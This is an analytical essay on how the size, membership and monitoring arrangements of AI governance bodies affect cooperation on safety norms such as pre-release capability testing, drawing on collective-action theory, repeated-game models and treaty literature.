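# How the size and composition of AI governance bodies affect cooperation on safety norms

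## What size, composition and trust mean for AI safety norms

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how the companies that build AI, or the states that host them, should act to limit harm. It may or may not be legally binding. Governance bodies set such norms, monitor compliance and sometimes enforce them. These bodies range from industry forums with a handful of corporate members to treaty organisations that nearly every state has joined. Political scientists and economists have long argued over whether small groups cooperate better than large ones, and people who design rules for AI now face the same question.

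One possible safety norm is that every developer tests a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack, before releasing it. Three companies could agree to this among themselves. Thirty states could agree to require it of the developers on their soil, and so could 190 states, roughly the membership of the United Nations. Both company-level and global arrangements have been proposed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 it was working with the other two companies on such a body. Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global agreement on AI that leaders would ratify at the November 2027 summit of the G20, the forum of major economies. The text of the norm could be identical in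 all these settings, but the number of parties who must rely on one another would differ greatly, and so would the share of the risk that the agreement covers.

### When skipping the test pays

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to test a model before release. Each cell in the table below gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and L is what a company earns by releasing an untested model while its rival waits for test results.

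| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, L |
| **A skips** | L, 0 | 1, 1 |

If skipping tests gives a valuable lead, L might be 4. A then does better by skipping, whatever B does. A gets 4 rather than 3 if B tests, and 1 rather than 0 if B does not. B reasons the same way, so both skip and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest social dilemma. In a social dilemma, everyone's individually best choice leaves everyone worse off.

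Now let L be 2, perhaps because customers shun untested models. A prefers to test if B tests (3 against 2) and to skip if B skips (1 against 0). Either outcome can last, but both companies prefer the one where they both test. This coordination problem is called a Stag Hunt or assurance game. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), fear of an uncooperative partner is the only reason to defect in a Stag Hunt, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma greed is also a reason.

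This difference determines how much trust can achieve. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, treat trust as the probability, p, that one company assigns to another's cooperation. With the payoffs above, A should test when 3p is greater than Lp + (1 − p). If L is 2, A should test when it thinks B is more likely than not to test. If L is 4, A is better off skipping even when it is certain that B will test. In a single encounter, trust can therefore lead to cooperation in the coordination problem but not in the dilemma. But companies meet repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues point out that the prospect of retaliation and reciprocity can make a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma more like a Stag Hunt.

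*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI risk scenarios in game form, matches capability races with the Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the Stag Hunt. A testing norm has features of both games, because testing is a safe practice that slows a developer down in a race.

The size of the danger also affects cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop technology while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither firm would gain by departing alone. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Group size cannot explain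 the change because the model always has two firms.

It is also possible that developers would all prefer a world without the norm. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both act unsafely earn 2 each per round, against 1 each if both act safely, so within a single round they have no joint interest in safety. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, when accumulated risk is counted. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the chance of ruin passes about 13 per cent. Companies that put the risk below such a threshold do not want what the norm offers, so a lack of trust is not what keeps them from cooperating.

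With more than two developers, the safety that testing produces becomes a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone whether or not they contributed to it. A company can free-ride by skipping its own tests while still enjoying the calmer market and lower accident risk that other companies' tests create. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains why some agreements invite more free-riding than others. A state can charge its treaty partners lower tariffs than everybody else, but it cannot emit less ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) towards them than towards outsiders. Gilligan regards cooperation as harder in the second case, where members cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits. Outsiders mostly cannot be excluded from protection against an AI disaster either, but a government can tie that protection to a benefit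 it can withhold, such as market access. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would make independent evaluation a legal duty for every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in the country, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes. Access to the Australian market would then depend on compliance, though the government has yet to draft the law.

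### Three numbers behind the word "size"

Arguments about small and large bodies often fail to distinguish the number of members, the number of actors whose conduct creates the risk, and the number of people who suffer if the norm fails. These numbers differed widely for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs. It came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community as members. They were a minority of the world's states, but according to Gilligan they accounted for 82 per cent of world CFC consumption. A thinner ozone layer put almost everyone at risk.

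For the testing norm, the size of a body may not match its coverage. A treaty among 190 states would include many that host no frontier developer, meaning a company that builds models at or near the most capable level. Their signatures might add legitimacy but little coverage. Three companies could account for much of frontier development and still leave out rivals who matter. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the organisers of the planned standards body do not expect its first round of evaluations to cover Meta and many developers of open models. Australia's plan has a single rule-maker and covers every frontier company in its market.

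The term "minilateral" is used inconsistently. It should mean cooperation among the few states that matter most to a problem, but the World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* lists a climate coalition with more than 100 members as an example.

A body's composition covers how much of the risky activity its members control, how alike their interests are, and how independent they are of those they oversee. It also affects whether outsiders should welcome the members' cooperation. Askell and colleagues observe that a price war is a collective action problem for the firms in it, and that consumers gain when the firms fail to solve it. Three AI companies that get on well might agree to test their models, but they might equally agree on a standard that keeps a fourth company out.

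### Familiarity and checks

Members of a governance body trust each other when they expect the others to comply even if they could gain by not doing so. This trust can grow with familiarity. People who do joint research and talk regularly learn who is working on what, which is partly why Askell and colleagues recommend such collaboration. Members can also rely less on trust if they can verify compliance. For the testing norm, verification might include an outside evaluator with access to the model or a duty to publish results.

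As a body grows, familiarity among its members requires many more relationships than verification does. Three companies form 3 pairs that need to know each other, 30 states form 435, and 190 states form 17,955. An inspectorate needs one working relationship with each member, so 3, 30 or 190. If small bodies owe their advantage mainly to familiarity, good verification should shrink that advantage, and a large body with inspectors might do better than a small one that relies on goodwill.

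Goodwill is especially unreliable in AI because so much development happens before release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed period, because a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. This result doesn't depend on the firms being strangers. Inspections also have limits, since someone has to trust the inspector, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. They suggest that the parties open up gradually, so that cheating at any one step brings little reward.

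### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from a payoff table like the one above. Their analysis covers two companies and leaves open how the problem changes with the number of developers, so the right-hand column below goes beyond their paper.

| Factor | In the testing example | Plausibly changes with |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A is confident that B will test | Size and membership |
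| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both test | Membership |
| Low exposure | A loses little if it tests and B skips | Membership, and rivals outside the body |
| Low advantage | A gains little by skipping while B tests | Membership, and size if breaches are hard to spot |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if neither tests | Membership, and the technology itself |

High trust has the clearest link to the number of members. *Escaping the State of Nature* cites David Hume's remark that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow but a thousand never will, and concludes that cooperation gets harder as players are added. The payoff table gives a sense of how much harder. If L stays at 2 and one untested release anywhere is enough to spoil the benefit for those who tested, a member should test only if it thinks the chance that all the others will test is above one half. If members decide independently,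 that requires about 71 per cent confidence in each fellow member of a body of three, 97.6 per cent in a body of 30 and 99.6 per cent in a body of 190. These assumptions are strong. Size is much less of an obstacle where a norm can survive a few defectors, and members who watch one another do not decide independently.

Membership largely determines the other factors. Shared upside grows with the share of dangerous development that the members control, so a body can increase it by admitting one important developer but not by admitting fifty states that have none. Low advantage depends on which developers are competing. Askell and colleagues expect close frontrunners to find cooperation harder, since a small saving in time could change who leads. This weakens the case for a three-company club, whose natural members are the closest rivals in the industry. Disagreement about the danger also makes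 cooperation harder, because the more cautious members fear the consequences of cheating and expect the less cautious to cheat.

A larger body may even keep exposure lower. A company that delays a release to test it can lose customers to any rival, inside or outside the body, and a small body leaves more rivals outside. On shared downside, the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups suggests that a member of a large group has less reason to consider its own effect on the common outcome.

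### Breadth, depth and the claim under test

Breadth is how many actors a norm covers. Depth is how much the norm makes them do beyond what they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define the depth of treaties similarly in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They use the definition to warn about compliance figures, because states can comply fully with treaties that require little of them. Likewise, a developer that already tests its models can join a testing pact and raise the compliance rate without adding any depth. Deeper agreements give members more reason to cheat, so they need stronger punishment. In the paper's example of two states that cut tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

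An agreement's depth on paper can also differ from its depth in practice, as *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* notes in its study of the world trade regime. Having few participants does not guarantee either kind of depth. In December 2026 King Charles presented principles for AI that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to write. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped to run the discussions, said the principles were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

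The strong claim for small bodies is that three parties will comply with a norm more reliably than thirty similar parties would. Testing this requires changing the number of members while holding composition constant, which real institutions seldom allow. A weaker claim is that small bodies reach deeper agreements but cover less of the risk. This could be true even if size had no effect on trust, because a small body can leave out reluctant parties.

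Gilligan disputes the weak form, arguing that the trade-off between broad membership and a deep treaty depends on holding all members to a single standard. In his example, eleven states range from the keenest on cutting pollution to the least keen, and those that join a treaty vote on one standard for all. If everyone joins, the sixth state's preference wins because it sits in the middle. If only the five keenest join, the third state's preference wins, and the treaty is deeper. When Gilligan lets states bargain over separate targets, the trade-off disappears, and a broad agreement can be even deeper than a narrow one.

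A testing norm could copy this by asking more of the strongest developers than of the rest, though it is less clear that this would provide the same safety. Cuts in pollution add up, so a large cut in one country makes up for a small one in another. But if the danger lies in one badly tested model, testing other models well does not make up for it, and a broad agreement with lenient terms for some developers would be only as good as those terms.

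## What theories of collective action predict about group size

Most arguments that small bodies cooperate better go back to Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to advance it, since each has a reason to free-ride. He expected this problem to get worse as a group grows, for three cumulative reasons.

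### Olson's case for small groups

A member who pays the whole cost of a collective good gets only part of the benefit. Let C be the cost, V the good's value to the whole group, and F one member's share of that value. The member gains by paying the whole cost itself if F is greater than C/V. Suppose a shared facility for testing AI models costs 20 and is worth 100 in total to the companies that would use it. Any company with more than a fifth of the benefit would build it alone. If the companies benefit equally, any one of them would do so in a group of four, where each gets 25 per cent of the benefit, but none would in a group of six, where each gets about 17 per cent.

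Olson called the group of four "privileged" because one member would gain enough to pay for the good alone. Even a privileged group gets too little of the good, because the member who pays ignores what further spending would be worth to the others. Inequality makes a group more likely to get the good. If one company among twenty had 40 per cent of the benefit, it would build the facility and the other nineteen would use it without paying. Olson described this pattern as exploitation "of the great by the small".

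Olson also argued that members of smaller groups are more likely to notice when someone stops contributing. If one of five members stops, the others notice the extra burden and may stop too, and fear of this may keep the first member contributing. Olson thought such an intermediate group might or might not sustain cooperation. In a very large group, nobody notices a missing contribution, so nobody reacts, and the member has no reason to contribute. Olson added in a footnote that what members notice depends partly on the group's arrangements, such as whether it publicises who has contributed. A safety body of thirty developers that publishes every member's test results could therefore behave like a much smaller one.

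The last reason is that larger groups are harder to organise. Members have to find one another, bargain over who pays what, and staff whatever they set up. The minimum amount of time and money this takes rises with the number of members, although the amount per member need not. Olson concluded that very large groups provide themselves with collective goods only when members are coerced or contributors get a separate reward. Australia's planned evaluation duty would be coercion in this sense.

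Olson also distinguished between inclusive and exclusive collective goods. Firms lobbying for an inclusive good, such as a tax cut, welcome new members because one firm's tax cut takes nothing from another's. The higher price that firms get by restricting output is an exclusive good, because a firm that stays out of the agreement can take their customers. They want few competitors in the industry but need almost all of them in the agreement, which gives any holdout great bargaining power. Olson noted that the same firms may pursue an inclusive good one day and an exclusive one the next. A testing norm for AI companies mixes the two, since the lower risk is an inclusive good but the sales lost to testing delays go to rivals.

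### When another beneficiary costs nothing

Olson's first reason depends on each member's share shrinking as the group grows. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed within Olson's own framework that the share often does not shrink. When a newcomer contributes to an inclusive good, existing members benefit without contributing more. This in effect makes them richer, so they cut their own contributions by less than the newcomer adds, and the total rises. With exclusive goods, congestion has the opposite effect and the total falls. Chamberlin disputed Olson's claim about the absolute amount provided. A larger group may provide more of an inclusive good and still fall further short of the amount that would be best for the group.

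The political theorist Russell Hardin made the same objection in 1982. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, explain it in terms of "jointness of supply", the degree to which a good costs the same however many people enjoy it. Bridges and laws both have high jointness of supply. Campaigning for a law, for example, costs the same whether the law benefits a hundred other people or a million. Oliver and Marwell accept Olson's argument where costs rise in proportion to the number of beneficiaries, but otherwise regard it as either a tautology or a mistake.

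Their examples show how a larger group can make collective action easier. Suppose one computer user in a hundred has both the interest and the money to connect a computing centre to an international network. A centre with 10 users has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, a centre with 100 users has about a 60 per cent chance, and a centre with 1,000 users is almost certain to include one. A larger group may also need fewer contributors. If a software package costs $125 and everyone would give $5, it takes 25 people to buy it. If the amount people would give instead varies normally around $5, with a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most willing users in a group of 100 can cover the cost, and the 16 most willing can in a group of 10,000.

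This argument implies that group size affects AI governance tasks differently, though governance bodies tend to bundle them together. A published method for detecting dangerous capabilities costs about the same to develop whether three companies use it or thirty do, so a larger body should find it easier to pay for. Inspection costs, however, rise with the size of the body because each additional developer needs inspecting.

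In Oliver and Marwell's examples, highly motivated members provide the good, and size helps because a larger group is more likely to include such members. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) models a group without them. Everyone faces the same non-refundable cost, and the good is provided only if a fixed number of people, more than one, contribute. Even in the best equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, the chance of success falls as the group grows, because each member has more reason to hope that others will contribute. A body of thirty similar developers could therefore fail to find the five volunteers needed for a joint exercise, even if a body of eight would have found them.

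Larger groups can have an advantage when groups compete. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled rival groups that lobby for a prize. If the cost of effort rises at least as steeply as its square, the larger group is more effective, even if its members must divide the prize among themselves. It can spread the work, and many small efforts cost less in total than a few large ones. This favours broad coalitions, whether they lobby for AI safety laws or against them.

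### Patience in a repeated game

Governance bodies last for years, so members can respond to a breach by withholding cooperation later. Suppose that in every period each of n members decides whether to contribute one unit, for example by paying for a test. Each unit gives every member, including the contributor, an individual return of a, which economists call the marginal per capita return. If a is below 1, a member loses by contributing in any single period, but if na is above 1, all members gain when all contribute. Suppose also that any breach ends cooperation permanently.

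A member that breaches saves one unit and forgoes the return on it, so it gains 1 − a once. It then loses na − 1 in every later period. Let δ be the member's patience, meaning the weight it gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. Compliance pays if

δ/(1 − δ) × (na − 1) ≥ 1 − a, or equivalently δ ≥ (1 − a)/(a(n − 1)).

If each member receives a fixed return of a = 0.6 from every unit contributed, four members need patience of at least 0.22, and twelve need only 0.06. If the members instead split a total return of 2.4 per unit, so that a = 2.4/n, four members still need 0.22 because each again receives 0.6. Twelve members then need 0.36 because each receives only 0.2.

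The effect of group size changes sign because size alters a different part of the calculation in each case. When the return a is fixed at 0.6, the gain from a breach stays at 0.4, while the loss per later period grows from 1.4 with four members to 6.2 with twelve. When the members split 2.4, the loss per period stays at 1.4, but the gain from a breach doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 over the same range, because a breacher gives up a smaller return on its own unit. *The effect of group size on public good provision* (Pecorino, 1999) reports a result like the fixed-return case in a richer model, where, with the level of provision fixed, the patience required for cooperation fell towards zero as the group grew.

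Protection from an AI disaster meets one condition of the fixed-return case, because one company's protection does not reduce another's. The case also requires each new member to add as much safety as the last. This is plausible if every new member is a frontier developer with dangerous models of its own, but less plausible if the same amount of dangerous development is spread over more companies. Each company's tests then remove less of the danger, and if they cost as much as before, the required patience rises as it does when members split 2.4. States that host no developer fit neither case. They enjoy the protection without reducing anyone else's, so admitting them leaves the developers' incentives roughly unchanged.

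The formula gives how patient members must be for compliance to last once it has begun, but it does not guarantee that they will begin. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) found that initial cooperation in laboratory games dropped sharply with group size. Punishment is also a problem. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that members who profit from a joint effort hurt themselves if they stop it to punish free riders. A company that believes its tests prevent accidents will be reluctant to stop testing just because a rival has.

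Other additions to the model can partly restore Olson's pessimism about large groups. Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, added a small fixed participation cost to a model in which firms lobby for a tariff, and this made cooperation impossible to sustain in large groups. Cooperation could survive the same cost when members instead valued a fully rival good directly. Wang and Zudenkova (2016), in *Non-monotonic group-size effect in repeated provision of public goods*, let members be temporarily unable to contribute. A larger group then has a scale advantage but also more free-riding, which outweighs that advantage once the group is relatively large.

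### False alarms and audits

So far we have assumed that members detect every breach and raise no false alarms. Suppose instead that each compliant member has an independent 2 per cent chance per period of appearing to breach the norm, perhaps because an evaluator misreads its records. The chance of at least one false alarm per period among n members is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 6 per cent for 3 members, 45 per cent for 30 and 98 per cent for 190. If any alarm ends cooperation, it would last about 17 periods on average in a body of 3 and about two in a body of 30, and would rarely survive the first period in a body of 190.

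False alarms also make breaches more tempting, because the future cooperation that a breacher gives up was likely to end soon anyway. If members always detect real breaches, the patience threshold must be divided by 0.98ⁿ. The results for the two cases are below.

| Members | Each unit returns 0.6 to everyone: no false alarms | 2% false alarms | Members split 2.4: no false alarms | 2% false alarms |
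|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 190 | 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.41 | Impossible |

When members split the return, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation in a body of 45 or more. With a fixed return, even 190 members need patience of only 0.16, but this low threshold offers little reassurance because they would probably comply for a single period and then stop cooperating after a mistake.

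Much of this fragility comes from punishing everyone when one member is suspected of defecting. A body could instead suspend the suspect, or punish everyone for a few periods and then resume cooperation. In work on groups that may contain "bad apples", members who defect whatever happens, Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that large groups need targeted punishments such as suspension. A large group almost certainly includes some bad apples, and unless the body can make them worse off than the rest, ordinary members do best by defecting too.

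Targeted punishment requires information about individuals. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) considers large games in which players see only a noisy signal that any one player's action barely affects. Threats of future punishment then have almost no effect, and play in every period must stay close to an equilibrium of the one-period game. AI companies would be in this position if they could observe only the industry's total number of incidents.

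*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) examines how much information a group needs to sustain cooperation when the number of players N, their patience δ and the amount of monitoring information K vary together. If (1 − δ)N/K grows without limit, players can do no better than if they more or less ignored the future. If (1 − δ)N log(N)/K shrinks to zero, random audits can sustain cooperation, with every player equally likely to be audited in each period. Information therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to membership. In a later version of the paper (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), where errors affect each member independently, cooperation is impossible if monitoring yields much less information per member than the rate at which players discount the future.

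An inspectorate that can examine three developers a year can cover all of a three-member body but only a tenth of a thirty-member one. With ten times the budget, it could cover all thirty. On this account, the number of members matters mainly because larger bodies cost more to monitor.

### The critical group

Scholars of international relations applied these ideas to treaties in the 1980s. Kenneth Oye argued in 1986 that cooperation becomes harder as the number of states rises, because common interests are harder to identify, some state is more likely to defect, and defectors are harder to punish without hurting others. One remedy he discussed was to break a large problem into bilateral or regional ones.

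Thomas Schelling pointed out that a large group may contain a smaller one whose members come out ahead by cooperating even if nobody else does. He called the minimum size of such a group k, and the smallest such group is the critical group. In 1985, Duncan Snidal used this idea to argue against the theory that international order needs a single dominant power. If a few moderately powerful states form a critical group, they can provide the collective good together.

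When members are equal, and each contribution costs its maker 1 and is worth a to every member, the critical group is the smallest number of members k for which ka is greater than 1. That is two members if a is 0.6 and thirteen if a is 0.08. When members are unequal, it also matters which ones take part. Suppose five developers account for 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the danger. Complying costs a developer 1 and removes its share of the danger, and removing all the danger would be worth 2 to each developer. A group therefore gains from complying, even if no one else does, only if it accounts for more than half the danger. The two largest account for 70 per cent, so each gets 1.4 for a cost of 1. If the largest refuses, the second largest needs at least two partners. The three smallest account for only 30 per cent, so they would lose money by complying without the others, no matter how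 much they trusted one another.

In *Think small to tackle the world's problems*, a Financial Times column written during an economic crisis, Moisés Naím urged governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and instead find each problem's "magic number", the smallest number of countries that can have the largest possible effect. He put it at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 per cent of emissions, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation. For trade he suggested the G20, which accounted for 85 per cent of the world economy. Other countries could later join on the founders' terms.

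Naím's number measures coverage, not whether the countries included would gain by acting, which is what makes a group critical in Schelling's sense. Twenty polluters can free-ride on one another much as two hundred can, and if the benefit to each were small enough, even all twenty might not form a critical group. For frontier AI, counting the few companies or states that control most of the computing power gives Naím's number but does not show whether they would gain by acting together.

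### Vetoes, inner groups and the order of entry

Small bodies might also reach deeper agreements. The political scientist Arild Underdal argued that when every party must consent, a group can adopt only what its least enthusiastic member will accept, which he called the "law of the least ambitious programme". David Victor drew on this law to argue that serious climate cooperation should start among a few important countries.

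When agreement must be unanimous, larger groups can end up with much weaker standards. Suppose the longest testing period each developer would accept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 days. Under unanimity, the expected standard for n developers is 100/(n + 1) days. That is 25 days for three developers drawn at random, about three days for thirty, and half a day for 190. With majority voting over the same preferences, the standard would stay around 50 days at any size. The standard falls under unanimity because every member has a veto, and a larger group is more likely to include someone reluctant. A three-member body that requires unanimity and has one very reluctant member can therefore set a weaker standard than a thirty-member body that decides by majority.

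Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, questioned the pessimism about large groups by looking at how large negotiations work. The postwar trade and monetary institutions had made it easy enough for poor and weak states to join, yet their many members did not all have to bargain together. States can delegate work to smaller committees, act through coalitions, or leave the hardest bargaining to an inner group of powerful members. Kahler thus concedes something to Olson, since a small group still does much of the bargaining. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, even cite Kahler for the view that multilateralism generally works only in small groups of intensive cooperators. The disagreement is more about whether 160 states will accept a text drafted by thirty others than about whether those thirty can draft it together.

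A body can also change its size over time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that many cooperative agreements begin with a few members that cooperate intensively and then admit others in sequence. As Stone and colleagues summarise the reasoning, newcomers dilute the agreement less when members join and vote in sequence than they would have as founders. Downs and his co-authors credited this strategy with the deep integration of the European Union and the success of some environmental institutions.

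The order in which members join matters because founders help choose the standard, while later applicants must decide whether to accept it or stay out. For example, three cautious AI companies could set a demanding test and then admit a fourth company that might have insisted on a weaker one if it had been a founder. This strategy works only if the fourth company eventually wants to join, and it may not if it can benefit from the others' safety measures without joining.

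### Which coalitions hold together

In economists' models of environmental treaties, a coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists assume in these models that members act in their joint interest, that each outsider acts in its own, and that everyone expects the remaining members to reconsider what they do if one leaves.

With equal states and the payoffs used above, the stable coalition is exactly the critical group. For example, with ten states and an individual return of 0.6, two states that both contribute get 0.2 each. Neither leaves, because the other would then lose by contributing alone and would stop, leaving both with nothing. A third state stays out because it gets 1.2 outside and would get only 0.8 by joining. If all ten states contributed, each would get 5.

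If the return is 0.105 instead, contributing is worthwhile only when all ten states do it. All ten join, but each gains only 0.05. Scott Barrett found the same pattern in 1994 using more elaborate models of environmental treaties, in which large coalitions are stable mainly when cooperation achieves little.

Later work found that the conclusion depends heavily on the cost and benefit functions that Barrett and others chose. Under more general conditions, a large coalition can be stable even when the potential gains are large. Staying can be worthwhile in a coalition of any size if a member's departure would make the others cut back sharply. In the ten-state example, the others carry on, so a state that leaves a large coalition loses only the benefit of its own small contribution.

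An extreme case is a norm that fails completely if one party breaks it. Suppose ten developers each pay 1 for testing and each gain 10 if all of them test, but get nothing from testing if even one skips. Every developer is then pivotal, so all ten can form a stable coalition, with a net gain of 9 each. The danger from a single badly tested model is somewhat like this. But each developer must be highly confident that all the others will test before it pays for its own test. The dependence on every member that discourages deliberate free-riding can therefore leave the group vulnerable to doubt and accidents.

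Lower compliance costs have an uncertain effect for the same reason. In the ten-state example, halving the cost of contributing would let a single state profit by acting alone, so the stable coalition would shrink from two states to one. The more general results include cases where lower costs increase membership. Cheaper evaluation of AI models could therefore widen a coalition or make it unnecessary, depending on how the remaining members would respond to a departure.

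### One dominant state

The models of equal members leave out the enormous differences in power between states, which are central to many international problems. Stone and colleagues included these differences in a repeated public-goods game. The largest state, which they call the hegemon, selects a coalition and demands the same level of effort from every member. A given effort is the same burden for every state, but it produces more of the public good in a large state than in a small one. If a member shirks, the hegemon stops production for several periods and then resumes it.

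Small states are the hardest to keep in the coalition. They get little back from their own effort, so they drop out first when the hegemon asks for more. The hegemon's threat to end the whole programme is also weakest against them, because it will not do so over the loss of a small contribution. A more powerful hegemon wants deeper cooperation and accepts a smaller coalition to get it.

In their simulations, Stone and colleagues held the combined size of the other states at 2 and increased the hegemon's size from 0.65 to 1. When the other states were mostly small, the average effort demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, and the combined size of the coalition fell from 0.88 to 0.64. When there were fewer states of more even sizes, the average effort demanded rose from 5.04 to 7.40, and the coalition shrank only from 1.25 to 1.09. The other states had the same total resources in both cases, so the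 broader and deeper cooperation in the second case came from the distribution of power.

The trade-off between breadth and depth also did not always appear. In one example, the other states have sizes of 0.12, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, and the hegemon can raise its demand from 10.45 to 14.88 by expanding the coalition from the two largest to all five. In another example, each expansion forces the hegemon to demand less because the marginal members are very small, with sizes as low as 0.02 and 0.07.

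The trade-off also depends on requiring equal effort from every state. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that setting a separate quota for each country could bring every state into the agreement, which is consistent with Gilligan's argument about individual targets. They keep the uniform rule because real agreements nearly always follow general formulas and negotiating individual quotas is slow and expensive.

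Every state in the model contributes if the hegemon can easily deny the benefits to states that do not, and a more powerful hegemon has a stronger preference for excluding them. For AI, the hegemon would have to deny something other than safety itself, such as advanced chips or market access. The model fits AI poorly in that it has only one rule-maker, whereas the United States and China each host frontier developers and neither can simply set terms for the other.

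### Who belongs inside

In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) conjectured that states restrict membership of international institutions more when the temptation to cheat is greater, in order to keep shirkers out. They compared this and their other conjectures with eight case studies of security, economic and environmental institutions. All three studies that addressed the membership conjecture contradicted it.

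This is partly because states rarely expel anybody, so the threat of exclusion does little to enforce the rules. Exclusion can also defeat the purpose of an agreement. If German industry pollutes a river and Dutch people downstream suffer, a treaty without Germany would not reduce the pollution. Koremenos and colleagues report that polluters tend to stay away from institutions built around sanctions, and that downstream states can sometimes pay them to cut back instead. Similarly, a safety body that leaves out the most reckless frontier developer would not reduce the risks from that developer.

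Other conjectures about membership had more support. Both studies that tested the link between size and centralisation found that institutions with more members centralise more of their work, which is consistent with the case for a common inspectorate. Membership also tended to be wide where there were disputes over how to share the gains and burdens of cooperation. In treaties on prisoners of war, broad participation mattered because it showed that states accepted one set of rules. AI developers that all want a test but disagree about which one to use may also need broad participation.

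Andrew Kydd's study of alliances supports restricting membership when states are unsure of one another's intentions, because a state that meets demanding entry criteria shows what kind of partner it is likely to be. An AI safety body could ask applicants to open their models to outside evaluators before admission. This condition would burden a developer that planned to cheat more than one that planned to comply, since the latter would have to let the evaluators in eventually anyway.

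## Formal models of AI developers and the number of participants

General theory leaves open whether small groups cooperate better, because the answer depends on how costs, benefits and monitoring change as members join. Formal models of AI development specify these changes, mostly by assumption. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) built the model most directly relevant to group size, and they recommend seeking agreement on AI norms in small, voluntary groups. They studied when people would follow ethical guidelines that nobody enforces. A survey they cite had found 84 documents of ethical principles for AI, most issued since 2016, but there was little sign that such documents changed anyone's behaviour.

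### How a norm spreads by imitation

The model has a population of 100 AI researchers in random groups of N, which might be laboratories or university departments. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1 and either gives up an amount c to follow a proposed norm or ignores the norm. A group succeeds if enough of its members follow the norm, for example half of them. If too few do, there is a probability r that every member loses a fraction m of the endowment, including those who followed the norm. Each member's expected loss from failure is r × m.

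Behaviour then spreads by imitation. The model repeatedly picks two researchers at random, and the first may copy the second. Copying is more likely if the second researcher's behaviour earns more on average. At the strength of imitation that LaCroix and Mohseni use, an advantage of 0.1 raises the chance of copying to about 62 per cent, from 50 per cent when the two behaviours earn the same. A norm therefore tends to spread if its followers earn more on average than those who ignore it. Researchers also occasionally change their behaviour at random.

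LaCroix and Mohseni tried group sizes from 1 to 20. They report that the advantage of following the norm falls as groups grow or the norm becomes more burdensome, and rises with the expected loss from failure. Even a norm that was easy to follow could fail to spread. For some parameter values, the population spent nearly all its time with hardly anyone following the norm, and for others, followers and defectors coexisted. Universal compliance was rarely the only stable outcome.

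Group size determines how much one researcher's choice affects the group's success. A group of one succeeds if its researcher follows the norm and fails otherwise. In a very large group, one person's choice makes almost no difference. Every large group also has nearly the same mix of followers and defectors as the whole population, so both types belong to successful groups equally often. The only remaining difference between them is the cost c, which favours defectors.

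### The chance of being pivotal

In any given group, a defector earns c more than a follower. Following the norm can therefore pay only if it changes whether the group succeeds, which happens when the other members are exactly one follower short. Let x be the share of the population that follows the norm, and q the number of followers a group needs. The chance that a member is pivotal is

P = (N − 1 choose q − 1) × x^(q − 1) × (1 − x)^(N − q),

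and following the norm pays if r × m × P is greater than c.

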